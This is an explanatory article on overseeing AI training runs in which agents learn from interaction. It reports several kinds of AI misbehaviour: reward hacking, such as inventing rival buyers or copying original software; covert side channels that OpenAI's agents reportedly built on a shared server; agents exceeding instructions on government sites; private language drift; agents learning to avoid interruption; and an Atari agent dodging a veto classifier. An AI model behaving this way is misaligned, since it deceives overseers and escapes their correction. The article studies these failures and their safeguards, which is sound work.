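# Monitoring, pausing and human review of AI training runs in which agents learn from interaction

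## How agents learn from interaction, and where a safeguard can act

Developers train many AI systems by letting them act and then adjusting them according to the results. A system may play a game, bargain with another system, write and run computer code or search the web. A program scores each attempt, and the training software changes the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. During training, developers can restrict what the system may do, record its actions, have software or staff review the records, and halt the process. Unlike tests of a finished product, these safeguards apply while the system is still changing and may already be acting on real computers.

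Cases of the practice go back about a decade. In 2017 researchers at Facebook trained negotiating programs whose messages drifted from ordinary English. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The systems in these cases share little beyond the loop by which they learned.

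### The training loop

A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. It becomes an *agent* when other software lets it take actions, such as sending a message or running a command, and feeds the results back to it. A *training run* is one continuous process of updating a model's parameters from data or experience. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), that experience is the model's own attempts at tasks. The model acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training software adjusts its parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

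For example, two agents might bargain over a used bicycle. The seller's instructions say the bicycle is worth 40 dollars to it, the buyer's say 100, and neither agent sees the other's figure. They exchange messages until they agree on a price or give up. The seller's reward is the price minus 40, and the buyer's is 100 minus the price. If they don't reach a deal, both get zero. Training then repeats five steps.

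1. The agents act. The software starts many bargains at once from the same parameters, and because a language model picks its words partly at random, the bargains go differently.
2. The software records *rollouts*. A rollout is the full record of one attempt at a task: inputs, reasoning, messages, actions and result. The reasoning part is the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers.
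3. A program computes the rewards. Suppose four bargains end at 60 dollars, at 80, without a deal, and at 60. The seller's rewards are 20, 40, 0 and 20.
4. The software updates the parameters. One common method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The average here is 20, so the four rollouts score 0, +20, −20 and 0. What the seller wrote in the second bargain becomes more likely, and what it wrote in the third less so.
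5. The software saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the parameters at that point in the run (in practice often only every so many rounds), and new bargains start from the updated parameters.

The score in step four applies to the whole rollout. If the seller got its 80 dollars by inventing a rival buyer, the update reinforces that lie along with the honest arguments. If the designers wanted honest bargaining, the lie is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way they did not intend.

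In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this averaging method to train a language model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest. Each of the two runs they studied had 25 rounds of 128 games, in groups of 16 that started from identical conditions. The model gained 1 point for every supply centre (a territory that counts towards winning) it took and lost 1 point for every centre it gave up, with a bonus of 0.2 for each centre above its starting number. It lost 0.1 for each malformed command and gained 0.02 for every message it sent while pieces were moving, whatever the message contained.

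### Self-play, designed collaboration and leaky isolation

*Multi-agent training* is RL in which two or more agents, or copies of one model, affect each other's experience, whether or not the designers intended it. It can arise in different ways.

In *self-play* a model's partner or opponent is a copy or earlier version of itself. The bicycle example becomes self-play if one model plays both seller and buyer. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has one model both set the tasks and solve them. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input for it, and a computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it sees part of this material and has to supply the output, an input that would produce the output, or the program. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds.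 This pushes the proposer towards tasks that are hard but possible. For example, it gets 0.75 for a task solved in two attempts out of eight. Further penalties apply to wrong answers and bad formatting. Training in both roles updates the same parameters.

The whole process can start from a single trivial program that returns its input. One 7-billion-parameter model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, although no person had written any of its training tasks. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi call the mechanisms behind the success of such training poorly understood.

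Zhao and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that a version built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, occasionally produced worrying chains of thought. In the example they quote, the stated aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They named this the "uh-oh moment" and concluded that their method still needs oversight, though it needs fewer people to write tasks. One odd sentence is weak evidence about what a small model would do, but it does show a gap in the training loop. The reward depended on the answer and its format, so the update did nothing to discourage the sentence, and if the answer scored above average, the update made such reasoning more likely.

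The second way agents shape each other's training is through designed collaboration. OpenAI explains in its technical report on a July 2026 security incident that it trains its most advanced models to communicate through a purpose-built tool. An agent can start a small number of subagents, hand them parts of its task and exchange information with them. The designers know where this channel runs and can record what passes through it.

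Finally, copies that the designers meant to keep apart may find ways to communicate. Each copy normally works in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent's actions can affect, but many sandboxes may use the same service, such as a server that supplies software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs of May and June 2026 used such a server as an improvised message board. OpenAI believes that the habit of using side channels came from training with the official collaboration tool, where cooperating had helped them. It based this view on reading old rollouts, so other causes remain possible. If OpenAI is right, developers cannot judge the safety of designed collaboration only by what agents do inside the official channel.

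### Why interaction makes oversight harder

A single agent can train on a fixed set of tasks, but when two agents train against each other, each one's training material changes as the other learns. Suppose the seller learns to hold out for 90 dollars. More of the buyer's bargains now fail, and the next updates push the buyer to concede sooner or bluff harder, so the seller also faces a different buyer. A reviewer who read last week's rollouts hasn't seen how the agents have since changed in response to each other. Average reward, the easiest number for engineers to watch, is little help because the two rewards in a completed sale always add up to 60 dollars. If one model plays both parts, it averages 30 dollars per sale whether the bargaining is courteous or full of threats.

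The bicycle reward also doesn't depend on wording. If the agents come to use a string of repeated words to mean "this is my final offer", both do as well as before, but a human reader can no longer follow them. *Language drift* occurs when agents' messages move away from ordinary human language as the agents are trained for task success. Facebook's bots are the best-known case. Two agents could also give an ordinary English phrase a private meaning, which a check for grammatical English would not detect.

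Training can also produce more text than anyone reads between one update and the next. In the Diplomacy experiment by Yan and colleagues, a rollout ran to about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so one round produced roughly 6.4 million. This was a relatively small project, with training costs of about 30,000 dollars.

Misbehaviour that earns reward can therefore shape the parameters long before a person sees it. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after July 2026, it found a case in which an agent had been asked to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. The agent had obtained the original and copied it into its answer. The automatic scoring gave it a positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues had hoped that rewards based on running code would help prevent the gaming that occurs when another model gives the rewards. This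 case suggests a limit to that hope, since a program can score a result correctly without detecting how the agent obtained it. Reading the rollout does not always show whether the agent misbehaved, either. OpenAI points out that developers often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from misbehaviour during training.

### Where each safeguard acts

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to safeguards "across all stages of the training process". The stage strongly affects what a safeguard can still change.

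| Safeguard | Where it acts on the loop | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on messages and tools | Before and during the agents' actions | Channels the designers overlooked |
| Logs | While the software records rollouts | Everything, until someone reads them |
| Monitor | On the record, before or after the update | Behaviour it fails to recognise |
| Human review | On a rollout, an alert or a proposed action | Whatever never reaches the reviewer |
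| Pause | Between updates | The parameters and all they have absorbed |
| End of the run | Between updates, for good | Saved checkpoints and copies in use elsewhere |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | After the harmful updates | The tasks and rewards that taught the behaviour |

Limits come earliest and reduce flexibility the most. A rule that the bicycle agents may send only numbers would make it harder for them to build a private code, but would also leave them little to bargain with. Limits can also be narrow. Zhao and colleagues rejected any program proposed by their model that used certain software packages capable of harming the computer environment, and they did so before running it. Such a check restricts which programs run but does not affect the reasoning that produced them.

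When copies of an agent are supposed to be isolated, a log of each rollout may not be enough to show that they are communicating. One copy can leave a note in a shared service and another can pick it up hours later, and each action can look harmless by itself. The shared service needs its own log, and someone has to read it alongside the rollout logs.

A *monitor* is software, often another model, that reads rollouts or internal activity and raises alerts. Its *recall* is the share of bad cases it catches, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. If 20 rollouts in 10,000 are bad, a monitor with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate catches 18 of them but also flags about 100 harmless rollouts, so only about 15 per cent of its alerts are genuine. Timing matters as much as accuracy, because engineers who are alerted before the update can discard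 the rollout or cancel its reward, but after the update the behaviour has already affected the parameters.

*Human review* means that a person examines a rollout, an alert or a proposed action, with or without the power to stop it. Reviewers can also decide whether a finished checkpoint may be used more widely. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra, its most powerful model line, must pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before more of the company's staff may use it. This check protects the checkpoint's users but comes too late to protect the systems that the agents could reach during training.

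A *pause* is a halt to training or use that the developers mean to lift. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while its largest planned run stayed on hold. Pausing use is a separate decision, since copies of a model's latest checkpoint can keep working in evaluations or for the company's staff while training is stopped. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, then restored limited access once new tests and monitoring were ready.

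A pause alone does not change the model. A bicycle-selling agent that invents rival buyers will still invent them when training resumes, unless engineers change the reward, the instructions or the parameters during the pause. Ending the run stops training permanently, but the saved checkpoints remain, and someone has to decide who may use them. Only returning to an earlier checkpoint removes what the model has learned since then, including anything useful. To do this, the developers must know roughly when the behaviour began and have a checkpoint from before then. They must also change whatever rewarded the behaviour, or further training will push the agent towards it again.

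Any case from 2017 to 2026 can therefore go wrong at several separate points. There may have been no readable record of the problem at the time, or a complete log that nobody opened. The person who noticed the problem may not have had the power to act. This is a practical concern even at a company with a large safety staff, since OpenAI promised clearer rules after the July 2026 incident on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. If someone did act, the action may not have worked, or the behaviour may have returned by another route. The response may also have led to lost training, extra staff time and false alarms, for which developers seldom give figures. OpenAI wrote that its response had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much.

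## Facebook's negotiating bots: keeping learned language readable

In 2017 a team at Facebook's AI research laboratory built software to bargain with people in ordinary English. The published experiment included two measures against language drift, which the team had adopted before any press coverage. Newspapers later dramatized the work as a story about machines that Facebook had to switch off.

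### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) set up negotiations in which two parties divided a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. The whole set was worth 10 points to each party, but each had its own private values for the objects. Every object had value for at least one party and some had value for both, so the two could not both score 10. Either party could end the talks without a deal after ten turns, in which case both scored zero. Both also scored zero if they recorded different versions of the agreement.

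The team first paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to negotiate with each other, and collected 5,808 dialogues. It then trained a neural network to predict each next word in these dialogues and the final division of the objects. This is *supervised* training, in which a model learns by imitating examples. The resulting model wrote fluent English but compromised too easily.

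The team then used RL to train the model, having one copy negotiate with another in 4,086 simulated conversations. They updated only one copy and kept the other fixed as the imitation model, because updating both had made their language diverge from English. A partner that has learned only from people is unlikely to respond well to an invented code, so using one earns little reward. After every four RL updates, the team also made one supervised update on the human dialogues, which pulled the wording back towards what people write.

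Some versions of the bot also planned ahead. Before each message, the software drafted ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average result. (The team called these simulations "dialogue rollouts". They are different from the training records called rollouts earlier.) The table gives average scores out of 10, counting failed negotiations as zero.

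| Version of the bot | Bot's score against the imitation model | Bot's score against people | People's score against the bot | Talks with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Imitation, then RL | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| RL with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

RL clearly helped against the imitation model, but against people it lowered the bot's average score from 4.7 to 4.3 because more of them walked away. Lewis and colleagues write that their RL agents outperformed the supervised ones in negotiations with humans, but for RL on its own this is true only if failed talks are excluded (6.4 against 6.2). Keeping the training partner fixed kept the bot's language human, but it probably also contributed to the problem, because the partner was unusually patient. The trained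 bots tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people.

The English did shift a little. Perplexity, which gauges how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on people's messages after RL. The team cautioned that this could reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse language. It published no scores for runs in which both copies learned, so the experiment doesn't show how much the two measures reduced bargaining skill.

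### What happened to the drifting bots

The garbled exchanges that made the bots famous came from earlier runs. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that in some initial experiments the team rewarded the bots only for achieving their goal. After thousands of conversations, the bots were using words in ways that people wouldn't. One wrote "i i can i i i everything else". Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, reads this type of message as an offer to take three objects and leave the rest. Dhruv Batra, another member of the team, explained the cause: "There was no reward to sticking to English language."

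Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own*, traced how the story grew. Facebook announced the research on 14 June 2017. A month later, the website Co.Design ran an article on bots inventing languages that quoted Lewis and Batra and included a sample of the odd dialogue. Between 30 July and 1 August, other outlets reused the sample and claimed in their headlines that Facebook had shut the system down.

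Lewis replied, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He confirmed that the team stopped the experiments in which the language had drifted. The team then started new runs with a different training objective, because it wanted bots that could communicate with people. In a post that Netimperative quotes, Batra objected that by the newspapers' standard every AI researcher "shuts down AI" whenever they stop a job on a machine. Facebook had also explained the remedy in its June announcement, more than six weeks before the headlines, saying that the team trained the model on humanlike language while applying RL to prevent it from developing a language of its own.

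This was an easy case for human oversight. The bots could only divide imaginary objects, anyone who read the messages could see the drift in their language, and restarting the experiment lost little work. The researchers intervened to make the bots useful, and the case is little evidence of how a company would act if stopping meant losing months of work.

The old story resurfaced in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posted about wanting private channels. Kahn points out that the models' parameters were no longer changing, so learning from interaction could not explain the posts. He thinks the models were more likely imitating science fiction and human forum users. Some of the most widely shared examples came from people marketing messaging apps or did not exist.

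### Why messages drift, and the divergence penalty

A reward that ignores wording allows language to drift, but a private code becomes established only if both agents are learning. Suppose the bicycle seller happens to write "price price" when it is about to walk away. If the buyer is also learning, its next updates may teach it to concede when it sees those words. The phrase then gets the seller a better price, so training makes the seller use it more often, which gives the buyer more practice at reading it. If the buyer were fixed, the phrase would probably not acquire a meaning.

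Kahn writes that Facebook's bots arrived at their code because it was the most efficient way to negotiate. That may be part of the reason, but one bot repeated "to me" eight times in a single message. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) reports a later experiment with translating agents in which messages grew excessively long because the sending agent had no incentive to stop. An inefficient habit can survive training if it doesn't reduce the reward.

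The general remedy is to make unusual language costly. Instead of maximising the expected reward alone, the software maximises

*expected reward − β × divergence from a model of human language*

The model of human language is usually a copy of the agent from before RL, or another model trained on human text. It assigns a probability to every possible message. The usual measure of divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, divide the probability the agent gave each message it sent by the probability the human-language model gives that message, take the natural logarithm, and average the results over the agent's messages. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and large if the agent often sends messages that are very improbable under the human-language model. The number β (beta) sets how many points of reward are subtracted per unit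 of divergence.

Take an invented example. An agent can send a code message that earns 8.0 or an English message that earns 7.5. Always sending the code has a divergence cost of 6, and always sending the English message has a cost of 0.5. (These costs mean that the human-language model gives the code message a probability of about 1 in 400 and the English one about 61 per cent.)

| | Code message | English message |
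|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| With β = 0.1 | 8.0 − 0.6 = 7.40 | 7.5 − 0.05 = 7.45 |
| With β = 0.05 | 8.0 − 0.3 = 7.70 | 7.5 − 0.025 = 7.475 |

English scores higher at β = 0.1, and the code scores higher at β = 0.05. They tie at about 0.091, where the code's extra half point of reward equals the penalty for its 5.5 extra units of divergence. If the code's reward were 8.5, they would tie at about 0.18. Designers therefore have to choose β without knowing how much reward a code that does not yet exist will bring.

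The comparison also assumes that the agent always sends the same message. If it can mix the two messages, a mixture scores highest under the formula. The best mixture uses the code about 38 per cent of the time even at β = 0.1, and about 99 per cent of the time at β = 0.05. A penalty of this kind makes drift rarer but does not prevent it.

### Three tests of remedies

Lee and colleagues designed a game in which they could measure drift exactly. One agent translated a French sentence into English, and a second agent translated that English into German. Both had been trained to translate beforehand. The first agent's reward depended only on the probability that the second agent assigned to the correct German sentence, so the intermediate message did not have to remain English. The researchers scored both steps with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one.

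They then added terms to the reward. One, similar to the divergence penalty, rewarded the first agent for messages that were probable under a language model trained on Wikipedia text. Another, which they called *visual grounding*, rewarded it for messages that a separate program could match to the picture the sentence described.

| Training | English message (BLEU) | German result (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
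| None beyond the initial training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, plus probable English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, plus probable English and picture match | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Freezing the first agent fully preserved the English but limited the German. When both agents learned from the task reward alone, the German improved, but the English score fell by more than half. The added terms recovered most of the English and raised the German score further, so the agents did not need a private code to do well in this game.

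Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the same game to test a remedy that needs no human text after the initial training. The software copies the current agent, the "student", to make a "teacher". The teacher practises the task with a partner for a limited time, then writes messages for a batch of examples. The student briefly trains to imitate these messages, and the cycle repeats with the improved student. Keeping the imitation short is meant to pass on regular features of the language without the teacher's odd inventions. In most cycles, the student's English was more probable than its teacher's.

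With ordinary joint training, the German score rose by 11.32 points and the English score fell by 10.2. With seeded iterated learning, the German score rose by 12.6 points and the English score stayed at its original level. The experiment passed error signals directly through the messages instead of using RL, but the agents still had only the task to learn from. The researchers also tested a mix of task training and supervised training on human text, which is similar to Facebook's interleaved updates. With a small weight on the human text, the German was good but the English drifted. Larger weights stopped the drift, but the German scores ended 0.9 and 3.6 points below those of seeded iterated learning. Facebook's method probably involves a similar trade-off.

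Lu and colleagues also switched their method off partway through training, after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps. Each time, the English score began to drop sharply while the German score kept improving. Long practice in readable English had not lastingly protected the agents from drift, so a developer who removes such a safeguard late in a run should expect drift to start. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) later reported in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that the method left agents worse at predicting human text and that the mixed method could collapse late in training. They combined the two methods.

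A third approach prevents the reward from changing the language model at all. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tests this in a game where a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener can pick the right one. The researchers trained a captioning model on human descriptions and then froze it. The model produced 20 candidate captions for each scene, and RL trained only a small added component that chose among them. This speaker communicated with human listeners better than the alternatives did, including a speaker fine-tuned in full with a KL penalty.

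A small test with people had shown that choosing among captions can be enough, because ordinary captions already contained the necessary information. On difficult pairs of scenes, human listeners picked the right scene 81 per cent of the time when given a random true caption, and 97 per cent of the time when the speaker chose a caption to tell the two apart. The approach would help less with a task that needs messages the frozen model never produces.

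### Readable reasoning under RL

The same problem now affects the chain of thought, which a model writes without a partner. Developers often reward only a correct final answer, which leaves the reasoning free to change. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote poorly readable reasoning and switched between English and Chinese. The company added a language-consistency reward for reasoning that stays in one language. According to Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, this made the reasoning more readable but harmed performance. They do not give the size of the effect, and they note that mixing languages may not strictly be drift, since bilingual people do it too.

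Sullivan and Koller argue that keeping a model's language close to human language unavoidably lowers the maximum reward it can reach. They define drift as the KL divergence between human language and a model's output, averaged over prompts. They prove that drift is bounded under supervised training, because the model has to stay near a fixed set of examples, but unbounded under RL that rewards only correct answers. They also prove that loosening any limit on drift raises the maximum reward.

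The last result is weaker than it may seem. Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so a model that reliably solves problems most people get wrong counts as having drifted. A proof that no person had thought of would also count, even if anyone could read it. The theorem concerns the highest reward possible in principle, which actual training seldom approaches, and it does not estimate how much a given limit reduces reward. Lee and colleagues' agents did better with limits than without, which is compatible with the theorem because they were far from the maximum either way. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they have not yet tested this part of their theory.

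Their experiments examined when drift occurs. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, five times with RL and five times with supervised training on written solutions. To measure readability, they showed three other models part of a model's reasoning, without the problem, and had them guess the answer it would reach. The RL-trained versions of Llama and Gemma were harder to follow than the supervised versions, even at similar accuracy. The two versions of Qwen barely differed. Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer. The researchers conclude that RL causes drift mainly when a model has to find new ways of reasoning.

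Three models and one set of problems are weak evidence for that, and Llama and Gemma still solved only 23 and 12 per cent of the problems after RL. With Llama and Gemma, RL-trained copies of the same model from separate runs on the same problems also followed each other's reasoning less well than supervised copies did. This result matters more for monitoring because, if it holds for larger models, a developer can't count on a separately trained copy to read what a model writes when its language is drifting.

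### When readable words change their meaning

Lu and colleagues, drawing on Lazaridou's team, distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift damages grammar, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". Semantic drift changes what words mean. In functional drift, an agent's words no longer match its later actions, as when it agrees to one deal and then carries out another. Penalties on improbable language work best against structural drift.

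One of Lee and colleagues' translation agents learned to write "punk" for "child". It did so in 15 of the 35 test sentences whose English version contained "child", although nothing in its training data linked the two words. The second agent still produced the German word for child. The researchers saw such swaps less often when they rewarded probable English, and not at all when they also rewarded a match with the picture. The pictures helped because they tied the words to something outside the conversation, but many messages, such as a claim about a rival buyer, have no picture to check against.

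Facebook's bots had a similar habit even with both safeguards in place. The version with RL and planning sometimes opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. In the human dialogues, those words usually came just before the end, and Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model had picked up this pattern and learned to use them to get its offers accepted. The bots also feigned interest in worthless objects so that they could "concede" them later. Those messages used words in their ordinary sense but were still misleading, which a language penalty does not prevent. A readable chain of thought may likewise be untruthful.

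*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a direct test of meaning. The procedure shows two agents the same events, checks whether they apply each term in the same way, and restricts them to the terms that pass. Repeating the test is meant to catch later drift. The procedure reduced disagreement between agents by 72 to 96 per cent in simulations and by 51 per cent with fine-tuned language models. However, it only checks that the agents agree with each other, so two agents that both used "punk" for "child" could pass. For human oversight, the test would have to include a person or a model that has not trained with the agents.

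All these remedies affect only the text that developers apply them to. If developers penalize the bicycle agents for unusual messages, the agents can still signal through the prices they offer, for instance by ending a final offer in 7. Similarly, almost anything that agents write when working on computers may carry a message, including the directory names that OpenAI's agents used in 2026.

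## Interrupting agents while they learn: the theory and an experiment with human vetoes

An operator who reads an alarming message during training may want to stop the agent that wrote it. But in RL, an agent learns from whatever happens during a task, including the operator's intervention. If intervening reduces the agent's reward, the agent may learn to avoid the operator rather than the behaviour that caused concern. An *interruption* here means that someone temporarily overrides an agent's actions and learning then continues, whereas during a pause the parameters stop changing.

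### What an interruption teaches

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time. When it does, the operator shuts the robot down and brings it inside to keep it dry, and the robot earns nothing. The average reward for fetching a box falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which the operator did not intend.

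Their definition of a safe interruption gives the agent two *policies*, which are rules that set the probability of each action in each situation. One is the agent's own policy, and the other is an interruption policy, such as "stop moving". When someone presses the button, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ (theta) and its own policy otherwise. The agent is *safely interruptible* if, under any pattern of interruptions, its own policy eventually performs as well as the best policy for a world without further interruptions, while θ rises towards 1.

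The probability θ has to start below 1 because an agent that always obeyed might never try some actions in the places where people always interrupt it. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − c/log *t*, where *t* counts the agent's steps and c is at most 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent still ignores about 7 per cent of button presses after a million steps, which is too many for an emergency stop. A smaller c reduces that share but slows exploration.

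The definition also assumes that the designers chose the right reward. It requires that an interruption teach the agent nothing, so a safe interruption, like a pause, does not correct a bad habit.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard RL methods. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. Suppose the action brings a reward r and leads to situation s′. Q-learning then changes the estimate as follows:

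*Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′]*

The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far one experience moves the old estimate. The discount γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Sarsa differs in one term:

*Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × Q(s′, the action the agent actually takes next)]*

Q-learning values a new situation by the best action available there, even if the agent takes a different one. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, including one that an operator forces on it.

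Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence with two locations and γ = 0.5. The agent can stay at the first location for 0.9 points a step, or keep moving between the two for 1 point a step. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 in total, and staying is worth 1.8. But at the second location, an operator may force an action that earns nothing. If that happens on at least half the visits, moving is worth less than 1.75. An agent that counts interruptions as part of the task will stay at the first location, where nobody can interrupt it.

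A single update shows how Q-learning and Sarsa differ. Suppose the agent has just moved to the second location and earned 1 point, and the operator now forces its next action. In the agent's table, the best action there has a value of 2 and the forced action has a value of 1. Q-learning moves its estimate for the trip towards 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, as if nobody had intervened. Sarsa moves its estimate towards 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the operator interrupts every other visit, Sarsa's targets average 1.75, which is already below the value of 1.8 for staying away.

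The proposed repair, Safe-Sarsa, updates the table using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. The operator still controls what the agent does. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible if the number of situations is finite and the agent keeps trying every action in each of them.

They also prove a weaker form of the property for an idealized agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable learner must come to resist its operators. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces agents with this property.

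### Interrupting one agent distorts what others learn

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the single-agent guarantee does not hold when agents learn together. In their example, Adam and Bob ride in two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front. Each car earns reward for arriving quickly and loses some for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car learns to tailgate and accept the small penalty because Adam then stops braking, even though Bob has never interrupted his own car. Adam can still take over, but he is afraid to brake if there is snow on the road.

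A simplified version of a game from their proof illustrates the distortion. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 point if they match. Without interruptions, B chooses 0 in 80 per cent of rounds. An operator then interrupts B in a random half of the rounds and forces it to choose 1, so B plays 0 in only 40 per cent of rounds.

| Rounds from which A learns | A's average reward for choosing 0 | A's average reward for choosing 1 |
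|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B interrupted in half the rounds | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Same, with interrupted rounds discarded | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Nobody interrupted A, yet A now prefers 1. If B is also learning, it will adapt to A's new preference, and the two may settle on behavior the operator never intended.

The distortion arises because A is an *independent learner*, which records only its own actions and treats everything else as chance. A *joint-action learner* records what every agent did. Its table has separate entries for "both chose 0" and "A chose 0, B chose 1", and the reward in each entry is the same whether B chose its action freely or was forced into it. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners meet their multi-agent version of the definition, provided that exploration continues and the update rule does not itself depend on interruptions. However, the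 table needs an entry for every combination of actions, so ten agents with two actions each need 1,024 entries per situation.

For independent learners, the remedy is to discard interrupted experience. After each step, every agent receives a signal showing whether any agent was interrupted, and if so, no agent learns from that step. This restores the guarantee, but the data loss grows quickly with the number of agents. If operators interrupt each agent independently in 5 per cent of steps, ten agents keep 60 per cent of their experience and a hundred agents keep 0.6 per cent.

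Discarding can also create a bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warned. If an action leads to an accident one time in ten, and the operator steps in only once the accident has begun, discarding those cases makes the action look perfectly safe in the record. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the decision to interrupt depends on the situation before the action, not on its outcome.

### A human veto, then an automatic one

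An operator may instead want the agent to learn from an interruption. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this with agents learning Atari video games. A person watched each frame and the agent's proposed action. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person blocked it, a safe action replaced it, and the agent received a penalty instead of its normal reward. After about four hours, the team used the saved decisions to train an image classifier to imitate the person's vetoes. The classifier then supervised the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

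Two of the researchers watched the agents play. Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the team chose one outcome in each game to forbid.

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle nears the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The character dies on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, down from one per 200 |

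Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The vetoes did not visibly harm learning in any game. Overseeing the agents was easy, though, because the team chose catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment. The overseer had to recognize when one was about to happen but didn't need to be good at the game.

The experiment went wrong in Road Runner because an agent can earn more points by dying at the right time and replaying part of the first level. An early version of the classifier kept deaths rare for 16 million frames, but then the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers watched videos and saw that the agent had found a way of dying that the classifier did not recognize. They spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor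 of 20. The agent had been trying actions at random, and the reward reinforced those the classifier failed to block, even though nobody had designed the agent to attack the classifier.

Agents that lost a large amount of reward for each catastrophe, but had no vetoes to block them, never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, even an agent that had mastered the game under vetoes attempted a forbidden move about once in 100 games. The attempts ended only when the researchers switched learning off and had the agent always choose its top-rated action. They concluded that once the agent rarely saw the bad outcome, further updates made it gradually forget what it had learned about it. The veto therefore has to stay in place for as long as the agent learns, as do the language safeguards that Lu and colleagues switched off partway through training.

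Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a simple product:

*time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the classifier*

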